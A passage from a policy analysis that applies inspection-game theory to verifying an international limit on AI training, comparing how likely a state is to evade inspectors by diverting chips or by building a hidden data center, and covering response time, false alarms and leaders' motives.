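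A reasonable person could put the detection rate for a hidden data center anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5. In the worked example, the state's chance of finishing unnoticed would then range from 87% down to 25%. The 77% chance for diversion falls inside that range, so the calculation can't establish which route is safer for a real state. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the rate would probably change during the project, since buying chips and building the site may attract more attention than running it.

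Setup times are uncertain as well. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed historical evidence and proposed methods of acquisition path analysis, and found that estimates of how long a path takes can be very uncertain and open to bias. In the example, the two routes would be almost equally safe if the hidden site took one year to prepare, but if it took four, the state would finish unnoticed only 49% of the time.

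### Detection that comes too late

The formula counts any discovery before training ends as a success for inspectors. But governments also need time to agree on a response and stop the run. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies inspections with a "critical time", the time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose.

Suppose governments need three months to respond. A state that diverted 100,000 chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would need only about 65 days, including setup, so even an alarm on the first day would come too late. The hidden site would be under construction for two years, which leaves plenty of time to act. Slow decision-making therefore favors diversion, particularly for smaller training runs, and a faster response could help inspectors as much as better sensors.

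Discovery after the run has finished can still deter a state if punishment follows. Suppose others eventually discover half of all completed diverted runs, perhaps by re-examining old records, but only a fifth of completed hidden ones. The state keeps the model but pays the full penalty. With the original numbers, both routes would then have an expected gain of about $13 billion, so diversion would no longer be the better choice. Late discovery helps much less if the model itself could cause a catastrophe, because no later penalty would undo that.

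### Ambiguous evidence

The worked example also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. Avenhaus shows that false alarms make deterrence harder, because they reduce the benefit of obeying. If an honest state expected to lose $10 billion through false accusations, the detection rate needed to deter diversion would rise from 0.76 to about 0.88.

False alarms create a second difficulty when inspectors can choose whether to inspect. If the state always obeyed, inspections would produce only false alarms, so inspectors would be tempted to stop. The state would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for inspectors to announce credibly, in advance, how sensitive their tests will be, and then always inspect. At the right level of sensitivity, the state's best choice is to obey. An AI agreement could apply this by specifying the sampling rate and the threshold for an investigation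 in its text, so that inspectors could not quietly relax them after a few uneventful years.

Not every discovery leads to a penalty, either. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson compare monitoring by a state such as the United States, which can deliberately obscure a violation it has found, with monitoring by an organization such as the IAEA, which in their model cannot. The difference would matter most for hidden data centers, because the search for them relies heavily on national intelligence agencies. If those agencies kept some of their discoveries quiet, a cheater would face a lower expected penalty than the detection rate suggests.

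### Leaders who do not calculate this way

*Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter in a book by specialists in inspection games, questions whether the "optimal" strategies derived mathematically earlier in the book have much relevance to real conflicts full of ambiguity and complication.

A government may not compare the two routes. One that feared an air raid, as Iraq did, might build a hidden data center even if diversion were more likely to succeed. A security service might prefer a site under its own control to one run by a company it distrusts. Leaders could also underestimate the risk of discovery because their subordinates are afraid to report problems.

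Fear of other cheaters would also change the calculation. Baker notes that weak verification gives states more reason to break an agreement first, in case others are about to do so. A state that thought its rival was already training a prohibited model would no longer expect a gain of zero from complying. It might accept a 25% chance of success because it expected to lose more by waiting.

When the IAEA analyzes acquisition paths, it considers what a state is technically able to do and does not judge the state's motives or intentions.
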